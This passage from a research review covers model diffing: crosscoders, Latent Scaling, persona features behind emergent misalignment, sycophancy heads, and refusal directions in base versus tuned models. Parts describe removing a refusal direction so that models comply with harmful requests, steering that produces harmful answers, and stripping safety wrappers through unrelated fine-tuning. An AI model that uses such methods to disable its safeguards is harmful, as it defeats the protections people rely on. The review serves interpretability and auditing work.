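The best length is $s - \mu$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\mu$. With $\mu = 0.4$, a concept that contributes 1 to the tuned model gets a direction of length 0.6. If it contributes 0.3 to the base model, its direction there has length 0, so the concept appears absent from the base model even though it is 30 percent as strong there as in the tuned model. The missing 0.3 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

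The second problem, latent decoupling, arises because one shared feature can have the same penalty as two separate ones. Suppose both models represent a concept with a direction of length 1. One shared feature of strength 1 has a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. The crosscoder could instead learn a base-only feature and a tuned-only feature, both active at strength 1 whenever the concept appears. Their total penalty is $(1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2$, and the reconstruction is the same. The training objective doesn't favor the shared feature, so a concept the base model already had can be mistaken for one that tuning introduced.

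Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in Gemma in which a tuned-only and a base-only feature pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts, and in some they almost never overlapped. Listing the tuned-only feature as a difference in those cases isn't entirely wrong, because tuning changed the contexts in which the model uses the concept. But both models encode the concept in the same way, so subtraction would make a change in use look like a new component.

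To detect both problems, the researchers developed a check called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature's direction in the tuned model and asks what multiple of it, $\beta$, best explains some target $y$ in each model:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f_j(x)\, d_j^T - y(x)\big\|^2 \qquad\qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{tuned}}}$$

A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means that the feature explains almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it explains as much there as in the tuned model. The test for shrinkage sets $y$ to what remains of the activation after subtracting all the other features. The test for decoupling sets $y$ to the reconstruction, in which another feature may encode the same information. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as specific to the tuned model if its shrinkage ratio is below 0.2 and its decoupling ratio is below 0.5, and most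 of the 3,176 features did not meet both criteria.

To fix this, they replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active, on average 100 per token here, and switches off the rest. Without a penalty on length, training no longer pushes a weak base direction to zero. The tie between a shared feature and a split pair also disappears, because the pair takes up two of the 100 places instead of one.

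| Features in Gemma 2 2B | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 134 features passed Latent Scaling, and they were much easier to interpret. One activates on false statements by the user, such as a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Others activate on questions about the model's own feelings, or on different reasons for refusing. The same artifacts appeared in two Llama models and in an L1 crosscoder that another team had trained on Gemma, so they weren't specific to one training run.

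### The count depends on the dictionary

The count of 134 doesn't establish how many features tuning added to Gemma, because BatchTopK has its own bias, toward shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it is chosen over a tuned-only feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias by letting each model choose its active features separately, they got more tuned-only features, but decoupling increased again, and the number of features that passed the check did not rise.

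Dumas and colleagues avoided the competition by training a dictionary directly on the activation differences, and found many more features specific to the tuned model than with the crosscoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead divided the dictionary in advance into shared features and features exclusive to each model. It compared a Qwen model with a Llama model and found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. These findings are plausible, but the researchers set the exclusive share of the dictionary beforehand, at 5 percent, so its size doesn't measure how much the models differ.

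Minder and colleagues measured how much of the tuned model's behavior the features account for. They used the kind of hybrid described at the start, adding features to the base model's activation at layer 13 and running the tuned model's remaining layers on the result. They measured the gap between the hybrid's output and the tuned model's own output as a KL divergence. Adding all the features closed 59 percent of the gap over whole answers and 78 percent over the first few tokens. To test the ranking by length, they took the 3,176 BatchTopK features ranked as most specific to the tuned model and split them into a top and bottom half. On the first few tokens, the top half closed 50 percent of the gap and the bottom half 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking failed to identify the features that mattered more, and the bottom half did slightly better than the top.

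The crosscoder also misses a great deal. Dumas and colleagues report that its features closed about 60 percent of the gap, and that the part of the difference it failed to reconstruct, added on its own, closed 60 percent too. This is a small factorial experiment:

| | Without the features | With the features |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the error** | 0% | 60% |
| **With the error** | 60% | 100% |

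The bottom right cell is 100 percent by definition, because the features and the error together make up the whole difference. The two separate effects add up to 120, so the interaction is −20 points. Some of this interaction comes from the choice of scale. For small differences, the KL divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the distance, so moving an activation halfway to its target closes about 75 percent of the gap, and moving it about 37 percent of the way closes 60 percent. "Recovers 60 percent" can therefore overstate how far the activation has moved.

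The dictionary trained on differences did better. Its features closed 88 percent of the gap, as noted, while its error closed only 30 percent. Using only the features that Latent Scaling marked as fairly specific to the tuned model, it closed 40 to 60 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent for the crosscoder. Part of that lead comes from having more features, but a much smaller version with 2,304 features still closed 37 to 55 percent. Even in the best case, the features that look new miss a large part of the difference between Gemma's two versions.

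### Finding small changes

Crosscoders have particular trouble with narrow fine-tuning because a rare change contributes little to the reconstruction error, so training favors common features that both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changes the training in three ways to correct this.

They set aside 80 percent of the dictionary for features that the models need not share. They also added a term to the objective that rewards these features for predicting the activation difference:

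$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(h^{\text{after}} - h^{\text{before}}) - (W^{\text{after}} - W^{\text{before}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

Here $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of the non-shared features, and the two matrices $W$ contain their directions in each model. Shared features don't enter this term, so they can't account for the difference. Finally, Kassem and colleagues collected answers to 200,000 general prompts, half from each model, and had both models read all the answers. Text that only one of the models would write tends to reveal what training changed.

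The ten test models resembled those used for ADL. Two had learned false facts, about baking and about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One played the hinting game with the word "gold", and one expressed a love of cats. Six showed emergent misalignment. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared features most skewed toward the further-trained model, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most. They found a feature tied to the training in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features yielded such a feature in six models, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features did so in four.

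Kassem and colleagues call those misses "false positives", but failing to find a real feature is a false negative. Their evidence on features that aren't real comes from comparing two identical copies of a Llama model. All the non-shared features had almost equal lengths in both copies, with relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, so the method did not produce false differences between identical models. For models that do differ, they report that usually only the top feature of the three controlled the behavior, and the others had no systematic effect. A feature can therefore have a much greater length in the further-trained model and still have nothing to do with the behavior under study.

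Steering with these features changed the behavior of the original models, which had never had the narrow training. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when the baking feature was added. The features for emergent misalignment likewise produced harmful answers in models that otherwise gave none. The later layers of the original model could evidently use a direction that the dictionary had classified as "not shared". The cat feature was less exact and also made the original model write enthusiastically about dogs, elephants and dolphins.

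### Rotated features

A feature can also look new because training moved it. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction representing a concept, and that dictionary methods can't currently tell a rotated feature from a new one. They add that BatchTopK may not prevent this kind of false positive.

Suppose the base model represents harmful requests with a unit vector $u$ and the tuned model uses a different unit vector $v$. A crosscoder could handle this correctly by learning one shared feature with $u$ in one decoder and $v$ in the other. But a shared feature has the same activation strength for both models. If tuning also changed when the concept is active, a single strength no longer fits both models, and the crosscoder may do better with two separate features.

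Latent Scaling would not catch the mistake. It tries to explain the base model's activations, which contain $f u$, using the tuned direction $v$. Putting these into the formula gives

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = u\cdot v = \cos\theta \qquad\qquad \beta^{\text{tuned}} = 1 \qquad\qquad \nu = \cos\theta$$

Any rotation of more than 60 degrees brings the ratio below 0.5, Minder and colleagues' cut-off for decoupling. At 90 degrees the ratio is zero, even though the base model represents the concept as strongly as the tuned model. A rotated concept can also look new in a dictionary trained on differences, because the dictionary's input is only $v - u$. At 60 degrees, that difference is as long as the original direction, and nothing in it shows that it came from an existing feature.

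Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in chat tuning, but there is a hint in the Gemma results. Among the shared features of the BatchTopK crosscoder, 39 percent had directions more than about 26 degrees apart in the two models. Some of that difference could be noise from training the dictionary, but rotation probably also affected some features that the crosscoder misclassified.

Rotating a feature may not change the model's behavior. If the later layers rotate with it, they read the feature as well as before, just as halving $A$ made up for doubling $B$ at the start of this section. But whether a feature is new or an existing one that has rotated matters a great deal for the question of pure insertion.

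### Persona features

One way around the problem is to look only for features the original model already had, as OpenAI researchers did for emergent misalignment. According to Barez and colleagues and Kassem and colleagues, the researchers trained a dictionary on the original model alone and used it to read the activations of both models on the same prompts. They then ranked the features by how much more active they were after the narrow training, and steered with the top ones (roughly 1,000, according to Kassem and colleagues) to see which controlled the misbehavior. Those that did were persona features, which correspond to a type of character the model can play. These features existed before the narrow training, but the training made them reliably active.

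On this account, training on a narrow set of bad examples strengthens a character that the model already had and that behaves badly everywhere, rather than teaching the model to be bad in each area separately. Kassem and colleagues' results fit this well. In the models trained on bad medical advice, steering with the main feature often led to risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones, which would be strange if the feature stored the training content. They also found a second feature in these models that controls refusal. Strengthening this feature made both the original and the further-trained model refuse harmless questions, and weakening it made them comply with harmful requests.

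A dictionary of the original model contains only that model's features, so it can show that an old feature became more active but not that a new one appeared. Reading only a crosscoder's list of tuned-only features creates nearly the opposite bias. Neither method alone can therefore establish whether tuning adds new features or changes how active existing ones are.

The approach also didn't transfer to ordinary chat tuning. When Dumas and colleagues tried it on Gemma, the features it selected weren't interpretable. Their possible explanations include not filtering features by causal effect, interference from template tokens, and too large a difference between the base and tuned models. If the last explanation is right, the method would be less useful for auditing because it would work best on models that tuning had changed least.

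### When the readable part isn't the part that works

A change that researchers understand well and can see clearly in the activations may still not be what improves the model. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions like "What month is four months after June?" Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, correctly answered every question whose target month fell in the same year, but only 36.3 percent of all 1,074 questions. After brief fine-tuning on a subset, it answered 71.9 percent correctly.

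Earlier work had shown that the model does these sums by placing numbers on circles, a little like the hands of a clock, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Fine-tuning made the circles visibly cleaner. This may improve arithmetic, and there is some causal evidence that it does. Todd and colleagues trained another copy only to clean up its circles, with no reward for correct answers, and it reached 73.3 percent accuracy.

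They then patched activations, which means replacing part of one model's activation with another model's during a run. At layer 18, where the model computes the sum, they replaced the 14 coordinates that describe the circles in the base model with those from a fine-tuned model. For comparison, they patched the directions along which the two models' activations differed most, which they found with a singular value decomposition of the differences.

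| Patched into the base model | From ordinary fine-tuning | From training on the circles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| The 14 circle coordinates | about 37% | about 37% |
| The top difference direction | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| The top 16 difference directions | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| 16 random directions | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Fine-tuned model itself | 71.9% | 73.3% |

The circles alone did almost nothing, even when they came from the model trained only on circles. Sixteen difference directions recovered 91 to 94 percent of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. That range slightly overstates their effect because the base model already scores 36.3 percent. The directions recovered 82 and 88 percent of the improvement over the base model. Todd and colleagues also chose the directions using the same questions they tested them on.

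It is hard to say what the 16 directions contain, because the difference correlates most with the number of months to add, while accuracy depends more on the sum. The number to add accounts for 64 to 73 percent of the variation in the difference, and the sum accounts for 44 to 47 percent. But when Todd and colleagues replaced each question's values with the average over all questions with the same sum, accuracy was still 60.5 to 62.9 percent. With averages over questions that add the same number, it fell to 38.5 percent for one model and 22.2 percent for the other.

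The fine-tuning changed the weights of only one early layer, layer 3 in one model and layer 4 in the other. All the differences at layer 18 were therefore indirect effects of that change, carried through more than a dozen unchanged layers. The later layers were also identical in both models, so this test avoids a weakness of the Gemma experiments, where the tuned model's own upper layers processed the result. But month arithmetic is a narrow skill with a single right answer, and the result doesn't show that refusal or honesty would fit into 16 directions.

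### What a tuned-only feature shows

One of Gemma's 134 tuned-only features is strongly active when a user asks how to build a bomb. It is not active when a user says they dislike French people, which activates another of the 134. Minder and colleagues added the bomb feature to the tuned model's activations and asked how to make cheese. The model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety precautions, but then gave some general information about the process.

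The tuned model's activations at layer 13 contain a direction associated with harmful requests, and the base model's activations on the same texts contain little of it. Adding this direction to the tuned model's activations causes something like a refusal. These findings can help an auditor decide what to monitor.

Tuning did not necessarily create a feature that seems exclusive to the tuned model. Minder and colleagues say a significant limitation of their method is that it can't separate features that tuning created from existing ones that became active in different situations. Barez and colleagues recommend treating every model-exclusive feature as a hypothesis. They add that even if a feature seems absent from the original model, that model may still have representations that could produce the same behavior. Kassem and colleagues' steering results are examples of this.

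The bomb feature also doesn't show where training changed the model. It appears at layer 13 because the crosscoder was applied to that layer. The weights responsible could be anywhere in the earlier layers, as they were in the month arithmetic.

Testing whether the feature is new requires examining the base model without assuming that it uses the tuned model's directions. A researcher could train a simple classifier on the base model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If the classifier succeeds, the base model already had the information, and the researcher could then steer along the classifier's direction to see whether the base model can use it. If both methods fail at every layer of the base model but work in the tuned model, the case for a new feature is much stronger.

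## Whether tuning adds to the base model's computation or reorganizes it

A part of a tuned model that looks new may be a part of the base model that training strengthened, moved, or connected differently to the answer. The earlier two-layer model, which multiplies an activation of 3 by 2 to output 6, shows how these cases differ.

| What training did | Activation | Multiplied by | Output | Difference in the activations |
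|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added a new part | 3 in the old part, 3 in the new | 2 each | 12 | 3 in the new part |
| Made the old part stronger | 6 | 2 | 12 | 3 in the old part |
| Changed how later layers read the old part | 3 | 4 | 12 | None |
| Moved the old part | 3 in a different place | 2 | 6 | −3 in one place, 3 in another |

Subtraction describes the new part correctly. For the stronger part, it shows the change in the right place, but the extra 3 isn't a separate component. The difference is a copy of the old part, so on a text where the old part had an activation of 1, the difference would also be 1. Subtracting activations misses a changed readout entirely, and subtracting outputs doesn't distinguish it from a new or stronger part. For the moved part, subtraction shows a loss and a gain, even though the model does exactly what it did before. Only the new part is pure insertion, and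 a real tuned model can contain all four changes.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which formats to use with users. This is called the superficial alignment hypothesis, and it is the best-known argument that tuning leaves the base model largely as it was. About 1,000 examples can turn a base model into a good instruction follower. Fine-tuning can also work by training added weights less than 1 percent the size of the model, and sometimes a well-designed prompt is enough without training.

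Critics objected that performance often keeps rising with more fine-tuning data, which would be odd if the capability were already there. The dispute was hard to settle because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a length. The complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help:

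$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, some compressed examples on which it first trains the model, or a set of extra weights. The model's own weights $\theta$ don't count toward its length. The hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model reduces the program needed for many tasks from very long to short. No one can compute the shortest length, so every program the researchers find gives only an upper bound.

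Some of these programs are tiny. On grade-school math problems, the three base models tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 percent. Reaching a model's best score can take a far larger program, so these results don't prove the critics wrong. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 600 kilobytes for its best math score, and a smaller model, SmolLM3, needed about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, anything beyond roughly one kilobyte barely helped either model. This may be partly because both developers had included the tests' training data in post-training.

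The results are good evidence that post-training needs to supply little information for such tasks. The hypothesis is compatible with pure insertion, but a small addition can also reorganize much of the model's computation. For example, a very short instruction to answer every question with the opposite of the truth would change how a model uses nearly everything it has learned.

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, proposed a mechanism closer to pure insertion. In their controlled experiments, fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It typically added a minimal transformation on top of them, a "wrapper", which made the capabilities look as if they had changed. When they trained a model further on a task that needed a wrapped capability, the capability returned after only a few training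 steps. They warn that a developer could remove a model's safety wrapper by training it on a task that seems unrelated to safety.

A wrapper changes how the model behaves but leaves the underlying capability in place. The quick recovery is hard to explain if training had erased the capability, but it doesn't show that the capability was unchanged, because a slightly damaged mechanism might also recover in a few steps.

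### The same circuit, with better results

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for a base model's existing mechanism inside models tuned from it. Their task lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and then asks what one of them contains. They studied Llama 7B, an early Meta model, and three models tuned from it. Two of the three were tuned only on arithmetic, but this still made them better at the box task.

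The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and these 72 locate the right object and then retrieve it. The researchers then left those heads intact in each model and replaced the output of all other heads with an average.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
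|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, with all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads scored almost zero, so the tuned models reuse the base model's circuit. Prakash and colleagues also searched the two arithmetic models from scratch and found larger circuits of 175 heads, which contained roughly the original 72. The additional heads did the same kinds of work as the original ones. They conclude that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism without fundamentally changing it.

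The table also shows that pure insertion doesn't explain the gains in the two arithmetic models. If training had only added heads, the original 72 heads should still score 66 percent by themselves. They score 72 or 73 percent, so 6 or 7 of the 16 points gained don't depend on any additional head. Some of that gain may come from the MLP layers, which the researchers left in place throughout, but the base model already had those layers too. Vicuna's result is much closer to what pure insertion predicts, but its training hardly changed how well it did the task.

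### Rebuilding a reasoning model from base-model parts

Constructive model diffing, the method of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, makes the most ambitious case for addition. It has three steps:

1. A small dictionary sorts sentences from the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, which correspond to operations such as checking an intermediate result.
2. For each category, the researchers train a vector that pushes the base model toward that kind of reasoning when they add it to the activations.
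3. The base model writes the answer while the thinking model reads along. Where the two would choose different next tokens, the thinking model's activation determines the category, and the researchers add that category's vector to the base model.

The results depend heavily on how the thinking model was trained. Two of the models started from the same base, Qwen2.5 32B, but one was trained with reinforcement learning and the other with distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning.

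| Training of the thinking model | Test | Base | Base with vectors | Thinking model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Grade-school math | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | Competition math | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation | Grade-school math | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Distillation | Competition math | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

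Across four models trained by reinforcement learning and three math tests, the vectors closed about 76 percent of the gap. For four purely distilled models, the average was about 8 percent; the paper's figure of 11 percent includes a fifth model that had both kinds of training. In the reinforcement-learning pairs, the vectors acted on only 5 to 12 percent of tokens, too few to supply the answers word by word. Choosing the category at random reduced the share of the gap closed from 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent in the two pairs tested, and random vectors made the base model worse.

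The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. The claim about reinforcement learning has good support, at least for math. The claim about distillation rests on a failure to reconstruct the gains, and the researchers acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may work less well on distilled models. If they are right, it matters for alignment because post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, so the difference between a base model and its tuned version would mix reused mechanisms with new ones.

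Even the 76 percent figure depends on running the thinking model alongside the base model. The thinking model reads the whole answer so far and determines where to intervene and what kind of reasoning comes next. The experiment therefore shows that base-model mechanisms can produce most of the gains when a tuned model directs them, but not whether the thinking model itself gets its answers from those mechanisms.

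### Information the answers don't use

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for reorganization by comparing what models represent with what they answer. Laubrock took six base models and their post-trained versions, with 4 to 12 billion weights, and asked them whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were students' chat messages, newspaper article segments and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts.

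To measure what a model represents, Laubrock trained probes, simple linear classifiers that try to tell the two kinds of text apart from the model's activations. To measure the answers, he compared the probabilities of the words for "AI" and "human" as the next token. Both measurements use the same scale, $d'$, from signal detection theory:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A $d'$ of 0 means the model does no better than guessing, and a negative value means it tends to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A general bias toward answering "human" doesn't affect $d'$, because it shifts all scores equally.

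The probes did well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. For the models' own answers, $d'$ was mostly near zero and often negative. Post-training made the answers worse on average. With the same plain prompt for the base and tuned versions, $d'$ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change across the six model families was −0.34 (95 percent confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). A fall of that size would take a model from ranking 50 percent of pairs correctly to about 40 percent. The average fall persisted when Laubrock varied the wording of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three wordings.

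Nobody trained these models to get worse at recognizing AI text, so the decline is a side effect that pure insertion doesn't predict. The decline alone isn't conclusive, because a new part could push the answer in the wrong direction while the old parts stayed the same. Interventions inside the models provide more evidence about what happened.

The first of these combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other. In Apertus, an open Swiss model, $d'$ on the textbook summaries was 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. It was 0.59 when the base model's first 8 layers were placed below the tuned model's other 24, and −0.50 for the reverse combination. This suggests that the weights responsible for the change are in the early layers, although researchers commonly expect fine-tuning to act mainly on late ones. The location is not certain, because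 both hybrids fell outside the range between the two original models.

The second intervention swapped activations between the base and tuned models at selected positions in the prompt. At layer 16, giving the base model the tuned model's activations for the text changed nothing. Giving it those for the question and answer cue after the text lowered $d'$ from 0.43 to −0.42, and the reverse swap at these positions raised the tuned model's $d'$ from −0.04 to 0.41. So by the middle of the network, the two models' representations of the text were interchangeable for this judgment, but the models differed in how later positions used the text. In the lower layers, the text activations carried part of the difference in Apertus but none of it in OLMo 2.

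Probes gave similar results. At the text positions, a probe trained on one version of a model worked almost as well on the other, with an average loss in $d'$ of at most 0.15 at any depth. At the answer position, the loss was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. In four of the six model families, even newly trained probes recovered less information there after post-training, on at least one kind of text. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning adds a new part and leaves the base computation undisturbed.

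The model still represents the distinction but no longer uses it properly, and neither subtracting activations nor subtracting answers would show this. The activations on the text would differ very little, and the difference in answers would make it look as if the model had lost an ability.

### When the same kind of change helps

Laubrock found the opposite effect for negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but some of the models answered badly. Supervised fine-tuning raised $d'$ from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2, and from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest possible value, in Apertus. Two other base models already judged these statements perfectly, so post-training could not improve their scores.

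Before supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained on statements without negation gave the wrong sign on negated statements in both OLMo 2 and Apertus. It had apparently learned a direction that tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe gave the right sign.

Training made this repair in OLMo 2 by changing how the model represents the statement, not only how later layers read it out. Inserting the tuned model's activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12, with the base model's later layers unchanged, transferred 82 percent of the improvement. Those layers could therefore already read the new representation correctly. In Apertus, the same exchange transferred at most 23 percent, so the same stage of training changed different parts of the two models on the same task.

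To find out what determines the direction of such changes, Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of whether news articles came from a human or an AI. The labels on these judgments were correct for some copies of the model and random for others. The table gives the $d'$ of the models' answers.

| Test texts | Random labels | Correct labels |
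|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same sources | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels made the model much better at telling AI from human writing in three kinds of text, but worse in the fourth, chats. The features that mark news as AI-written apparently mark chats as human-written. Laubrock checked this with a probe for AI-written news, trained in the base model before any of this fine-tuning. The probe's scores on individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Fine-tuning barely changed the probes at the text positions. It had connected the answer to something the base model already represented, and the connection carried over to chats, where it was wrong.

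This is the clearest case of a changed readout, because the researcher controlled the training. It also shows why a single difference can't represent what training added. Relative to random labels, the effect was 2.2 points of $d'$ on newspaper segments and −0.4 on chats. However, the experiment doesn't explain the original drop of 0.34, because the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the damage from OLMo 2's official fine-tuning. Laubrock sees partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis in these results, because the representation of the text mostly survived post-training.

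### Stronger heads for the user's opinion

Sycophancy is closer to what alignment researchers worry about, and here the evidence suggests that tuning strengthened a component the base model already had. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong answer. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from a run without the user's wrong answer, and measured how far this moved the model back toward the right answer, on a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery).

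The heads that mattered in Llama 3.1 8B were those in the early layers, which pass on the user's stated opinion, and those in the late layers, which retrieve whichever answer the model gives. Chen and colleagues then repeated the measurements in the base model.

| | Late heads (retrieve the answer) | Early heads (carry the opinion) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between base and tuned effects | 0.96 | 0.68 |
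| Slope of tuned effects on base effects | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, tuned | 0.118 | 0.116 |
| Average effect of the same heads, base | 0.117 | 0.051 |

A slope of 1 means that heads have the same effects in both models, on average. The slope for the late heads is almost exactly 1, so subtraction would correctly cancel their effects. Seven of the ten strongest early heads in the tuned model are also among the ten strongest in the base model, but the effect of the early heads as a group is more than twice as large in the tuned model. Post-training evidently amplified a route to sycophancy that pretraining had produced.

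The doubling is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the comparison uses the heads with the largest effects in the tuned model, and heads chosen that way will tend to show smaller effects in any other model. The slope of 1.33 doesn't have this problem and suggests a smaller increase. The tuned model also received the questions inside its chat template, while the base model received plain text, so some of the difference may come from the format.

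"Stronger" is also ambiguous, because the measurement records how much a head's output changes the final answer, and that depends on both the head and the later layers that use its output. The stable late heads make a general change in the upper layers less likely, but the layers in between may still respond more strongly to the early heads.

### Four properties, four different results

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares four properties, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and reports a different result for each.

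For factual knowledge, researchers traced which layers and positions a model relies on when it judges statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France." The maps for the base and tuned versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher on every set of statements. The researchers then moved activations between the models. Base activations almost always worked in the tuned model, but tuned activations often failed in the base model. This is some of the best evidence for addition, because it is what we would expect if post-training kept the old representations and added new ones. However, the tuned model's upper layers may be able to use base activations that its own lower layers no longer produce, so the result doesn't prove that the old representations were kept.

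Truthfulness changed even less. Du and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates true from false statements, and the base model's direction could flip the tuned model's "true" and "false" answers about as well as the tuned model's own. They also examined neurons that adjust a model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first. These neurons were largely the same in both models, so they don't account for the difference in confidence between base and tuned models, and its cause remains unknown.

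Refusal was the exception. The researchers computed a refusal direction in each model from the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. They removed each direction from the tuned Llama's activations on harmful requests, which should reduce refusals, and added it to the activations on harmless requests, which should cause them.

| Direction taken from | Refusals of harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
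|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |
| A version with supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| The tuned model itself | 1% | 100% |

The refusal direction found in the base model hardly worked, and it pointed a very different way from the tuned model's. Tuning may have added a new mechanism or reorganized an existing one, and the angle between the two directions isn't enough to tell which. The base model's direction may also mostly represent the topic of a request rather than refusal, because the method compares harmful requests with harmless ones, not refusals with answers, and the base model refused only 21 percent of the harmful requests.

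The old direction still seemed to be connected to refusal in the version with supervised fine-tuning only. When they added it, that model refused 85 percent of harmless requests. The two tuned models come from different developers who used different data, so comparing them doesn't establish that the connection survives the first stage of post-training and disappears later.

### Why reuse doesn't establish pure insertion

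Nearly all this work finds that tuned models reuse parts of the base model. Pure insertion is a stronger claim because it also requires the reused parts to work as they did before. The arithmetic models still use the 72 heads of the box circuit, and the tuned Llama still uses the early opinion heads, but in both cases the heads' contribution has changed.

A tuned model can also pass a test of reuse while using the same part in a completely different way. The news probe in Laubrock's training study identified something that existed before fine-tuning and stayed nearly the same throughout. Only its influence on the answer changed, which was enough to make a model much better at judging newspaper articles and worse at judging chats.

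Pure insertion can still hold for particular components. The late heads in the sycophancy experiment come closest, because their effects match in size as well as location. But that result covers only one model and one kind of multiple-choice question, and the early heads in the same network fail the same test. A researcher who wants to subtract therefore has to check the assumption for the specific component and prompts, rather than for the tuned model as a whole.

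## What the base model already contains and what else tuning changes

Suppose nothing interacted, so that post-training really did add its effects on top of an unchanged base model. Subtraction could still give the wrong answer to a question such as why the tuned model refuses harmful requests. Write $r$ for the refusals that the base model already produces, $s$ for those that come from safety training, and $o$ for those that come from everything else in post-training. Then

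$$\text{tuned} - \text{base} = (r + s + o) - r = s + o$$

The result leaves out $r$, which is part of the behavior, and includes $o$, which has nothing to do with safety training.

### Base models already refuse

Base models can already refuse harmful requests, although many researchers used to assume that models learn this only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48 percent on average and the chat versions 90 percent. Both refused about 3 percent of harmless requests. Subtracting the base rate from the chat rate leaves 42 percentage points to attribute to post-training, less than half of the chat models' refusal rate.

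In two of the base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing a single refusal direction from the activations nearly eliminated refusals. The direction found in the chat version worked in the base model too, so in these models post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed. The difference between the two versions would understate that mechanism, because most of it is in both and cancels out.

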